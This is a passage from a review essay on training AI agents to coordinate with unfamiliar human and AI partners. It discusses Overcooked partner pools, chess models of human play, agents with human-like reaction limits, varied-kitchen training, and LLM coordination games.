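By contrast, the rankings given by Wang and colleagues' participants were broadly consistent with the scores. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues asked people to rank the agents by performance and by how well they cooperated, and offered a bonus for reaching 160 points with any agent in a kitchen. Strouse and colleagues asked which partner people preferred, so the answers could depend more on how irritating or pleasant an agent was. Kang and colleagues asked something in between, whether "the AI partner and I coordinated well as a team", on a scale from 1 to 7.

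A team's score also doesn't show how much each partner contributed. In a cooking trial in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), teams of one person and one agent scored about the same from game to game, but the number of dishes each partner delivered varied. The agent could do most of the job alone, which would mask any improvement by the person. Pairs of people started with less of a shared strategy and improved as they worked one out.

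*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* uses people's feedback as its main measure because an agent that goes along with someone's preference for a less efficient way of cooking may lower the score and still be the better assistant. In its trial, several methods earned similar rewards in the simpler kitchens, but people consistently preferred the agent trained with hidden preferences.

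## How far a half-trained agent resembles a person

The agent that people preferred in that trial had practised with partners that had preferences of their own, whereas FCP's weaker partners are just agents whose training stopped early. Strouse and colleagues describe these partners as a way to simulate different levels of skill. That could mean that a half-trained agent plays like a half-skilled person, or only that practising with half-trained agents prepares an agent to work with people, which is all the method requires.

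Training can work even when the practice partner doesn't resemble the later partners at all. In the button game of Gessler and colleagues, the Bob who trained with a random Alice later succeeded with Alices who behaved nothing like her.

How closely a half-trained agent resembles a person matters more when the right response depends on why the partner is doing badly. For example, if a cook is slow to bring a plate, the agent should leave the soup to them and start the next one, but if the cook never learned to serve, the agent has to serve the soup itself.

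### Two ways to cook badly

An untrained checkpoint acts almost at random. Later checkpoints have some skills but not others, and the order in which agents learn them depends largely on the reward. Agents that earn partial points for putting ingredients in a pot can learn to do that without learning to serve, as the self-play agents in *PopGen* did.

People who have just read the instructions for Overcooked know that soup has to be served, but they can't keep up with the game. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) report that people wait in about 55% of time steps because the game runs so fast, while a near-optimal self-play agent never waits. They consider speed the main human weakness in these fairly simple kitchens and find little difference in strategy between people and self-play agents.

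A cook who knows the whole routine but acts in only 45% of steps might deliver roughly half as much soup as an expert. FCP's filter uses only the reward, so it would rate that cook the same as FCP's middle checkpoint.

People also make the same mistakes repeatedly. A common model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, treats each lapse as independent of earlier ones. It gives a sequence of actions a probability that rises with its total reward:

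P(sequence) ∝ exp(β × reward of the sequence)

A higher β means a person who is closer to optimal. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* applies the same idea to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Suppose that on any given day one commuter in five walks to work by a longer route, and one person has taken it four days in a row. If each day's choice is an independent lapse, the chance that they take it on the fifth day is still 20%, but if people choose a route and stick to it, the chance is close to 100%. In some environments, the model that assumes independent lapses predicted people's actions no better than random guessing, while the habit-based model adapted to a person within a single game of under three minutes.

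However, not every human error is a habit. *Maia-2* (2024), which predicts the moves of chess players at different skill levels, predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones, partly because bad moves are more random.

| Source of trouble | Half-trained agent | Person new to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Is stuck, or has not learned what to do next | Needs time to look, decide and press a key |
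| Missing skills | Whatever training has not yet taught | Few, once the rules are clear |
| Repeated mistakes | Nearly random at first, then the habits of its training run | Personal habits, with some random slips |
| Missed changes | Receives everything in its view at once | Notices some changes late or not at all |
| Aims | Trained only on the game's reward | May care about other things too |

The two columns overlap in places. A cook standing in a doorway blocks it whatever the reason, so an agent that has learned to walk around a stuck checkpoint can also walk around a person who is thinking. But the checkpoint gives it no practice with a person who is about to do the right thing half a second late.

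### Weakened chess programs

Chess offers a more direct test of whether stopping training early makes an agent play like a weaker person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) sorted human players on the website Lichess into nine bands by rating and drew 10,000 games from each band, or about 500,000 positions per band. They then checked how often various programs chose the move the person had played.

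If a weakened chess program plays like a weak person, it should predict weak players' moves best. The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, each limited in how many moves ahead it could search. All 15 predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the strongest versions predicted best for players at almost every level.

Leela is closer to an FCP partner because it learns by self-play and the researchers weakened it by stopping its training early. It matched people's moves more often than the limited versions of Stockfish did, but any one version matched weak and strong players about equally often. An early Leela checkpoint therefore doesn't correspond to a particular level of human skill.

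The researchers had more success with Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned from human games in one rating band. Each network was best at predicting the moves of players at or near the level it had trained on. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) later reported that its model, Allie, predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for a version of Maia. Human errors evidently have enough structure for a model to learn, but the model has to train on human games that contain them.

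This counts against the idea that checkpoints resemble people, though chess players have more time to think than Overcooked players do, and their mistakes are probably different. The same test would be easy to run in Overcooked by checking how often FCP's checkpoints match the recorded actions of slow and quick players. But a poor match would not show that the checkpoints are poor training partners, since the chess study did not involve people cooperating with Leela.

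### Partners with hidden preferences

All of FCP's partners, from novices to experts, trained on the game's reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues object in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that people often want something slightly different from what the game rewards.

A kitchen called Distant Tomato was designed to show how a pool of past checkpoints can miss a preference that a person might have. Onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice. Mixed soup is worthless. Every self-play run in the FCP pool settled on onions, and the FCP agent learned to cook only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. More checkpoints from the same runs would not have helped much, because none of those runs produced a cook with a steady preference for tomatoes.

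Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), builds a pool of 36 partners:

1. List events such as taking an onion, putting a tomato in a pot or delivering a soup. Give each a random weight, typically −10, 0 or 10. The game's own reward gets a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners don't care about the score at all.
2. Train a partner on this private reward alongside a teammate that earns only the game's reward, as ZSC-Eval does for its test partners.
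3. Do this 36 times and keep the 18 partners that differ most.
4. Add 18 ordinary partners, which are the initial, middle and final checkpoints of six MEP agents.

The final agent then trains with this pool on the ordinary reward. HSP supplements past checkpoints, which still make up half of its pool.

The filter in step 3 is needed because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. It measures the variety of a set of partners S by counting events:

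D(S) = Σ over pairs i, j in S of Σₖ cₖ × |nₖ(i) − nₖ(j)|

Here nₖ(i) is the average number of times event k happens when partner i plays with its training teammate, and cₖ is 1 divided by the highest such average in the pool. Suppose one cook pots 30 onions per game and takes 4 dishes, while another pots none and takes 8. If 30 and 8 are the highest counts in the pool, the distance between the two cooks is 30/30 + 4/8 = 1.5. The filter starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that raises D most.

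The full method averaged 107 points with human proxies in Counter Circuit. Skipping the filter enlarged the pool to 54 but lowered the score to 84, so near-duplicates hurt performance. A pool with only biased partners scored 97, which suggests that ordinary checkpoints also helped.

But the filter rewards partners for being different without checking that anyone could work with them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* makes the related criticism that population methods in general struggle to include enough variety to cover real people without including so much that cooperation becomes impossible.

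Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward would lead a partner to follow it. The proof constructs this reward from the policy itself, so that it favours whatever the policy already does. Hidden rewards can therefore describe any person who doesn't adapt, but random weights on a short list of events may still never produce that person's behaviour.

In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent scored 278 with a scripted cook that only handled tomatoes, while the FCP agent scored 16. The difference was smaller with people. Sixty volunteers, most of them new to the game, were split evenly among five kitchens. They first played freely with four kinds of agent and ranked them, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. The table shows average scores in those 24 games with the agent in the first of the two starting positions. The pattern was similar in the other position.

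| Kitchen | FCP | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 339 | 336 |
| Coordination Ring | 185 | 186 |
| Counter Circuit | 128 | 158 |
| Distant Tomato | 351 | 332 |
| Many Orders | 312 | 384 |

HSP was clearly ahead in Counter Circuit and in Many Orders, a kitchen with three recipes and three pots. It had no advantage in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method. People who want a high score have good reason to cook onion soup there, and FCP is well prepared for that. But when a pot already contained some tomatoes, the FCP agent never added another, while the HSP agent did so 1.4 times per game on average. In free play, people ranked HSP above FCP in all five kitchens.

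Hidden preferences matter most when people feel free to follow them. Someone trying to earn a bonus may suppress a preference they would act on at home.

The trial also removed much of the difference in speed between people and agents. Yu and colleagues made each agent stand still for seven steps before every action, because earlier participants had felt uncomfortable with faster agents and unable to contribute much. The delay is a sensible way to make an agent pleasant to work with, but it doesn't teach the agent anything about slow partners, and it isn't an option in tasks that require quick action.

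### Partners with human reaction times

Landing a spacecraft is such a task. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) uses a modified version of the game *Lunar Lander*. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, and neither can land alone. The game runs at 50 frames per second.

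Instead of stopping training early, Simmons and colleagues gave their partners some of the physical limits that people have:

- **Slow reactions.** A partner acts on information that is 80 to 110 milliseconds old on average, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After each action it needs a further 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start another. The exact delays vary from moment to moment, with occasional long lapses.
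- **Missed changes.** A partner notices a change in speed only if it exceeds a certain percentage of the last speed it noticed, between 7% and 11% depending on the partner. A similar rule applies to tilt.
- **Long presses.** A partner has to hold a key for at least 80 milliseconds.

A partner with a 10% threshold that last registered a speed of 0.5 treats any speed between 0.45 and 0.55 as unchanged. It still detects slow drift eventually, because it compares the current speed with the last one it registered, not with the previous frame. The partner always has access to which key it is pressing, since a person can feel that without looking.

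Each partner was given its own randomly drawn delays and thresholds, learned to fly the whole craft alone under them, and was then frozen. The result is roughly an expert that reacts slowly, whereas an early FCP checkpoint is a novice with perfect reflexes. If Yang and colleagues are right about where people lose time, the slow expert should resemble a person more closely.

A small pilot gives some support for this. Twenty people from the researchers' department and their colleagues each flew ten solo games, and 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents flew the same ten. These are six of the 22 features that the researchers compared:

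| Average | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time using neither control | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

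To combine all 22 features, the researchers used a measure called energy distance:

distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are two randomly chosen players from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E is the average. Subtracting the differences within each group keeps a varied group from counting as distant just because it is varied. Constrained agents were closer to people than unconstrained agents were, at a distance of 4.12 compared with 7.41. But two random halves of the human group were typically only 1.19 apart, so the constrained agents were still easy to tell from people.

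Some of this likeness was inevitable, because an agent that must hold a key for 80 milliseconds can't produce 47-millisecond presses. More impressively, the constrained agents were also closer to people in speed, tilt and position at the end of the flight, which no rule controlled directly. The unconstrained agents were closer on five features, including idle time and the time taken to correct a tilt. The constrained agents probably corrected tilts too quickly because they could still see exactly how fast the craft was rotating and so could anticipate the tilt.

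The constrained agents were also too similar to one another. Their scores had a standard deviation of 50, compared with 211 for people, who tended either to land consistently or to crash nearly every time.

The pilot study doesn't show that constrained partners are more humanlike than FCP's checkpoints, because its unconstrained agents were fully trained, with an average score of 286 and hardly any variation. A half-trained agent would crash more often, and might be closer to people on some measures and further from them on others.

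Simmons and colleagues compared the training methods by giving each a pool of 45 training partners. They then tested ten agents per method with four kinds of new partners: constrained agents, FCP checkpoints, agents from a population, and agents that had learned in pairs. The scores below are calculated from the averages they report.

| Test partners | Agent trained with constrained partners | FCP agent |
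|---|---|---|
| Constrained agents | 203 | 183 |
| FCP checkpoints | 277 | 280 |
| Population and paired agents | 262 | 258 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because neither agent had trained with partners of those kinds. The difference is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 10.0, so it doesn't show that either method is better.

The paper emphasises a different result. When FCP agents moved from new partners of their own kind to the other three kinds, they lost 48 points, while agents trained with constrained partners gained 63. But constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so the move favoured agents trained with them and put FCP agents at a disadvantage. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison of the gain and the loss. Without constrained partners, FCP's loss shrinks to about 22 points.

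The agent trained with constrained partners had a 21-point advantage with new constrained partners, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 44. This is the result that matters if people are more like constrained agents than like FCP checkpoints. Constrained partners also differed from one another far more than FCP's checkpoints did. The standard deviation of scores across constrained partners was over 100, compared with at most 29 for the other kinds of partner.

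A planned trial with 100 people should help settle the question. Each person is to play 20 games with each of four kinds of agent and 40 games alone. The October paper describes the trial as scheduled, and no results appear to be out as of early December 2026.

### What a little human data adds

Hidden preferences and reaction delays are both guesses about people. Recordings of real play could show which guesses are right, but a few recordings cover few situations. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces GAMMA, a method that learns the range of possible play from a large simulated pool and uses a small amount of human play to learn how people tend to act. The adversarial search of Chaudhary and colleagues builds on a similar model.

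As in that model, an encoder compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history) − β × KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) )

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The KL term measures how far apart two distributions are, and it keeps the encoder's lists close to a bell curve around zero, so that a random list drawn from that curve will usually decode into a plausible player. The cooperator gets a new partner decoded this way for every game.

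The researchers run recordings of people through the encoder and average the resulting lists to get z̄. They then draw partners from a bell curve around z̄ instead of zero, so more of them resemble people. They also adjust the decoder using the recordings. They had 15 recordings of about 1,200 steps each for Counter Circuit, and 38 of about 400 steps each for Multi-strategy Counter, a new kitchen with onions and tomatoes.

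Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent. The table gives the average scores for seven of them.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26 | 34 |
| Model of the FCP pool | 58 | 65 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 64 |
| Model of the MEP pool | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human play | 54 | 85 |
| Model of human play | 60 | 78 |
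| Model of the MEP pool, adapted to human play | 91 | 93 |

The combined method did best in both kitchens. The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the best earlier method, but the scores in its table work out to leads of 20% over the MEP pool in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone in the new kitchen. The 9% lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

The best way to see what the human data contributed is to compare the two models of the MEP pool, one with adaptation and one without. Human data added 10 points in Counter Circuit, or half a soup per game, and 5 in the new kitchen. Liang and colleagues don't test these differences for statistical significance. Judging by the published standard errors, the gain of 10 is probably real, but the gain of 5 could easily be chance. Making better use of the simulated pool helped more in the new kitchen, where replacing the MEP pool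 with a model of it added 24 points.

The model also more than doubled FCP's score in Counter Circuit without any new agents or human data. The original pool contained only eight runs with three checkpoints each, and the model could fill the gaps between those 24 players. So checkpoints can contain useful material for simulating people even if no single checkpoint plays like a person. But the model can't supply behavior that is missing from the pool. The CoMeDi pool contained no cooks who used tomatoes in the new kitchen. Agents trained with that pool scored 27 there, and using a model of the pool raised the score only to 35.

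In this trial, training with a clone beat FCP in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues treat this as evidence for using human data, especially in complicated kitchens, but it is at least as much evidence that the trial's FCP agent was weak. With people in Counter Circuit, MEP scored 2.9 times as much as FCP in this trial, but only 1.1 times as much in the trial by Yu and colleagues. However, a small FCP pool can't explain why the agent trained with a clone also beat the much stronger MEP agent in the new kitchen, by 85 to 64.

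When Liang and colleagues used a small set of recorded human games to adjust the whole model instead of just the decoder, an early version did badly in the new kitchen. They suspected that it had memorised those games, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model largely fixed the problem.

Yang and colleagues found another way to get more from scarce human data: they started the human model from a trained self-play agent. They reasoned that people are closer to optimal than to random, so human recordings are better used to teach an expert how people fall short than to teach an untrained network to cook. They trained clones on one game in each of 20 kitchens, then tested them in five new ones. A clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup in the new kitchens, while one that started from the self-play agent could complete the whole task.

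The two clones predicted the recorded actions about equally well. Most of those actions were waiting, so the blank clone could score well by predicting that the player would wait. A model can therefore match people's actions on average and still be a useless partner. Cooperators trained with the improved clones generally scored highest, though sometimes by small margins. However, the experiment used simulated people in both the recordings and the tests.

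One argument for going without human data is that agents trained with simulated partners already do nearly as well. In the GAMMA trial, the best agent that used no human data scored 89% as much as the combined method in Counter Circuit and 95% as much in the new kitchen. Chaudhary and colleagues later trained an agent with partners from a model of simulated play and reached state-of-the-art results when it played with people. They leave human feedback to future work. Recordings of human play also go out of date as people learn, and the trial's participants scored more as they played more games. A recording of two people cooking together also doesn't show how either would adjust to an agent.

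Cost is a weaker argument, at least in the kitchen task. The recordings for the new kitchen amount to about 50 minutes of play at five steps per second, while Liang and colleagues' main experiments took about 3,600 GPU hours.

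## When the task changes as well as the partner

Strouse and colleagues tested their agents in the same five kitchens where the agents had trained, so their results cover only new partners. Most later work has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, and almost all of them deal only with the range of partners. A household robot would face a new person and a new kitchen at the same time. Repeating FCP for each new kitchen would solve this in principle, but at the original settings each kitchen would need another 33 training runs.

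### One agent in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, turned FCP's approach around by varying the task and keeping a single partner. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains one agent by ordinary self-play, but in a newly generated task for each game. Where FCP maximises the average score over a pool of partners, CEC maximises it over tasks m:

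average of J(π, π; m) over the generated tasks

The researchers first tried this on a small grid. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points for as long as they stand on different green squares. One can go up and the other down, or the reverse, so there are two conventions, as in the corridor. An agent that responded perfectly to either would score 0.955 out of 1, because walking to the squares takes a few steps. CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 when paired on an arrangement they had never seen. FCP agents did worse even though they had trained on that arrangement, and they failed once the researchers moved the squares.

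For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a kitchen generator:

1. Pick the walls of one of the five standard kitchens at random and remove everything else.
2. Put onions, plates, pots and serving counters in random places, with at least one of each within reach of a cook.
3. Add a second set of objects wherever there is room.
4. Place the two cooks, and half the time turn the whole kitchen by 90 degrees.

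The generator can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It rejects any that match the five standard ones, which the researchers kept for testing. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps.

In cross-play, CEC averaged 130.5 points over the five standard kitchens, more than the self-play, FCP and E3T agents that had trained in those kitchens. The FCP and E3T agents scored zero in 100 other generated kitchens, which is less surprising given that each had trained in only one kitchen. The test also favoured CEC, because the 100 kitchens came from the generator used in its training, and even the standard kitchens have walls it had encountered there. These tests did not include a new room shape or a new recipe.

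Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. People scored higher with CEC than with FCP (p < 0.001) but lower than with E3T, which had the advantage of training in the test kitchen. They still rated CEC the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and they collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that readily gives way will earn less when the person's plan is poor.

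The advantage over FCP did not hold up when another team ran the comparison. Kang and colleagues report these cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | FCP | CEC |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 |

The two middle rows show no clear winner, and FCP is well ahead in the others. Kang and colleagues trained CEC for 3 billion steps and each FCP agent for only 30 million, so CEC was not short of training. Jha and colleagues tested six seeds per method and Kang and colleagues tested ten, which may be too few for a reliable average. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yokai tend to fall into separate clusters, so a few unlucky seeds can shift an average. I would not assume that CEC beats a pool in a kitchen known in advance. Its clear advantage is that one training run covers many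 kitchens.

### Why varied tasks can replace some varied partners

CEC trains only with itself, so its ability to work with strangers is surprising. Much of the reason is probably state coverage, the range of situations the agent sees in training. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found one self-play agent that always went clockwise and another that always went anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. CEC trains in a new kitchen every game, so a memorised route is useless. The agent has to learn what a pot is for, wherever the pot is, and it sees its partner in different places.

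Records of where the agents walked fit this explanation. CEC agents spread their time more evenly over Counter Circuit and were mostly near the objects needed for cooking, including both pots. The self-play agents seemed to visit at most one pot. A single CEC agent could work with both the clockwise and the anticlockwise agent.

Varied tasks get rid of conventions that depend on a particular place, such as "I use the left pot", but may not get rid of those that make sense anywhere. "Always walk clockwise" works in every kitchen with a loop, so two copies of an agent could follow it through 3 billion training steps and still collide with an unfamiliar partner.

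Zhang and colleagues found that such conventions do survive. They trained self-play agents across generated kitchens and put them all in the same situation in the ring, holding an onion in the bottom-left corner. Some preferred to go up, starting a clockwise circuit, and others right, starting an anticlockwise one.

### Varying the kitchens and the partners together

If CEC agents still differ in their conventions, they can serve as a partner pool. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), published in November 2026. They trained agents by self-play across generated kitchens and froze early, middle and late checkpoints of six of these agents. They then trained a cooperator with this pool, also across generated kitchens, so its score is an average over both partners and tasks.

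Jha and colleagues had already tried something similar, combining CEC with E3T by making the partner act at random half the time. The average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2, and during training the combined agent scored about half as much as CEC alone. The researchers thought it would need a larger network and more training because it had to handle the partner's random actions as well as a changing kitchen.

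Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving the cooperator a second thing to learn. At each step, its memory produces a list of numbers, z, that sums up the game so far. One part of the network uses z to choose an action. Another part uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen, and training subtracts a penalty for bad predictions:

objective = average score − λ × average of [ −log p(next state | z, own action) ]

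The next state depends on what the partner does. If the partner is about to drop an onion in a pot, a correct prediction must show one more onion there. So z must contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen for the predictions to be accurate. Cross-play scores were clearly lower when the researchers removed the prediction task.

The first test was a foraging game with two goal locations, in which both players must reach the same goal and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar locations. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as CECP. Training on varied tasks evidently did not stop agents from developing private ways to choose between the two goals.

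It isn't obvious why CEC did so much better in the similar game with green squares. In that game, the generator also moved the players' starting positions, so each player would often have had an obvious square to go to. In the foraging game, the players have to agree on one goal, and the better choice may be less clear.

In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score over the five standard kitchens, even though, unlike FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, it had never trained in them. It also did best with human proxies. In 100 unseen generated kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen again failed, and CECP outscored CEC.

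Seventy-three people then played in either the ring or Counter Circuit, each playing one 200-step game with each of six methods: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC and CECP. People scored significantly more with CECP than with any of the others. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

These results are good evidence for CECP as a whole, but they don't isolate the value of the pool. CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task, so part of its lead may come from prediction. Training a CEC agent with the same prediction task would separate the two effects. CECP also needs seven runs of 3 billion steps, while CEC needs one. The trial with people used two kitchens that were new to the agent but resembled its training kitchens, so it tests a modest change of task.

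### Reading a partner's skill from the cooperator's memory

Zhang and colleagues also used the checkpoints in CECP's pool to test whether a cooperator registers how skilled its partner is. They recorded z while a CECP agent played with early, middle and late checkpoints, and trained a linear classifier to predict the partner's stage from z. The classifier did better than chance throughout and improved as the game went on. The same test on a CEC agent's memory showed no such pattern, which makes sense because a CEC agent's partner is always exactly as skilled as the agent itself.

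An agent has a reason to track its partner only if the best action depends on the partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) requires this of the kitchens it uses to study partner modelling. A pool of partners ranging from beginners to experts easily meets this requirement.

The researchers then applied the classifier to games with people. The people it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. A much closer match was unlikely, because the classifier has to assign everyone to one of three stages of an agent's training, and people new to the game do not play much like early checkpoints. Self-reported experience is also a rough guide to how well someone plays over 200 steps.

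To test whether the information in the memory affected what the agent did, Zhang and colleagues compared the cooperator's actions in situations that had come up repeatedly with partners from all three stages. Their measure amounts to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its action probabilities with early, middle and late partners. A cooperator that always used one pot with late partners and another with the rest would score about 0.64. For every agent in every standard kitchen, the average divergence was higher than when the researchers shuffled the stage labels (p < 0.001).

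In one example from the ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the cooperator is carrying an onion. With a well-trained partner, it tends to drop the onion in the right pot, which is closer, and leave the partner to bring more. With a less trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and add the third onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking. In Cramped Room, another agent tended to move away from a partner in the early stage.

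So the cooperator behaves differently with weak and strong partners in the same situation, as practice with past checkpoints was supposed to teach it to do. This doesn't prove that the estimate the classifier reads from z changes the action, because z also holds other information about the game. A stronger test would be to change that estimate in z directly and see whether the cooperator switches pots.

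The cooperator's predictions about movement also carried over to people. It predicted where a person would move next better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored higher with it. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that skilled partners are easier to predict. People may also have scored higher because the cooperator happened to predict them well.

### When a varied pool is worth its cost

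Outside the kitchen game, the benefit of a pool ranges from none to large. In *PopGen*, a varied pool improved results with new partners in all four games. In the four-goal task of Kang and colleagues, self-play agents scored 77 in cross-play. FCP's pool raised the score to 236, about three times as high but still far below the maximum.

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) found a game where the benefit of training with varied teammates was hard to detect. Two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. In the baseline, the four agents learn independently, always with the same teammates. In the alternative, each role has three policies that learn by different algorithms, and the line-up changes every game. The researchers then replaced one teammate with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm.

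| Training | With training partners | With a new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Same teammates throughout | 125 | 129 |
| Rotating teammates | 153 | 175 |

Agents trained with rotation scored 35% more with the new teammate than agents trained with plain independent learning, though rotation took three times as many steps. The difference wasn't statistically significant because scores varied so much from game to game, with standard deviations of 154 and 180. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take over 200 games per method, so the results don't quite support LeRoy and Kolb's conclusion that independent learning matches rotation.

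The first row of the table is more convincing. Agents that had trained with the same teammates throughout did no worse when one of them changed, so there was no loss for a pool to reduce. LeRoy and Kolb think this is because teammates who are still learning keep changing, which prevents an agent from relying on their habits. That can't be the whole explanation, because independent learners in Hanabi and Overcooked also train with changing partners and still develop private conventions. Perhaps agents have little to agree on when the task is spotting and chasing targets, as in Asymmetric Advantages.

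Even where conventions do clash, a pool may not be the cheapest remedy. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, changed just one setting of ordinary independent learning. Most such algorithms add a small bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight α, and the researchers raised α. After training, they made each agent always choose its most likely action. These are average scores in Hanabi:

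| Players | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

The higher α was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. Self-play scores hardly changed with two players, falling from 24.51 to 24.48.

A small game shows why this works. Two players earn 2 points if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if either plays safe. With low randomness, a pair can come to prefer A or B during training, and players from different runs then average 0 when paired. With enough randomness, each player faces a partner who chooses A and B equally often. A and B then each earn less on average than playing safe, so players in every run learn to prefer the safe option. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, a high enough α always leads to the same policy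 from any starting point.

That policy is not always good. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. Some good plans need a partner who acts reliably, and too much randomness rules them out. The Hanabi trial by Hu and colleagues also suggested that high cross-play scores don't guarantee success with people.

The finding casts some doubt on the kitchen comparisons. In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving up to α = 0.5. Jha and colleagues trained their self-play, FCP and CEC agents with α = 0.005, a hundredth of that. Self-play in a fixed kitchen might have done much better with a different α, and that change alone might have produced part of the improvement that seemed to come from varying the kitchens or partners.

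Training with a pool can also make an agent less skilled. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that agents trained with a wide range of generated partners, many of them ineffective or uncooperative, received less reward to learn from and ended up less proficient than a simple best response. Before building a pool, it makes sense to train a few self-play agents at several values of α and pair them with one another. If they already work well together and with a few deliberately awkward partners, a large pool will probably add little.

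### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Large language models have learned from text about a wide range of tasks, so they might be able to coordinate with strangers without this training. In November 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues) tested this in nine small games.

In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A pair with an agreed code for the light scores 10, but strangers with no code average 0 if they use the light and are guaranteed 5 if Alice removes the wall.

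Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that any code would be arbitrary but still used the light, with "on" meaning a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean a dog and called that the natural reading. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but this fell to about 5% when it was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy. It then turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

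More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe plan, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Unlike kitchen agents, the models can use the meaning of words, and they matched human players in a guessing game that depends on everyday inferences from hints.

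None of these models had trained with a partner pool for the games, so the results are not a test of FCP or CECP. They suggest that broad experience of tasks does not replace practice with partners who follow different conventions, much as CEC's varied locations were not enough in the foraging game. Hayler and colleagues leave combining coordination training with language models to future work.

The paper's remedy was a short shared instruction to avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. With it, the models consistently removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games. But in games where the players could have worked out a code during play, the instruction made them play too cautiously to try. The remedy also assumes that the designers on both sides have agreed to use it, and a human player has made no such agreement.
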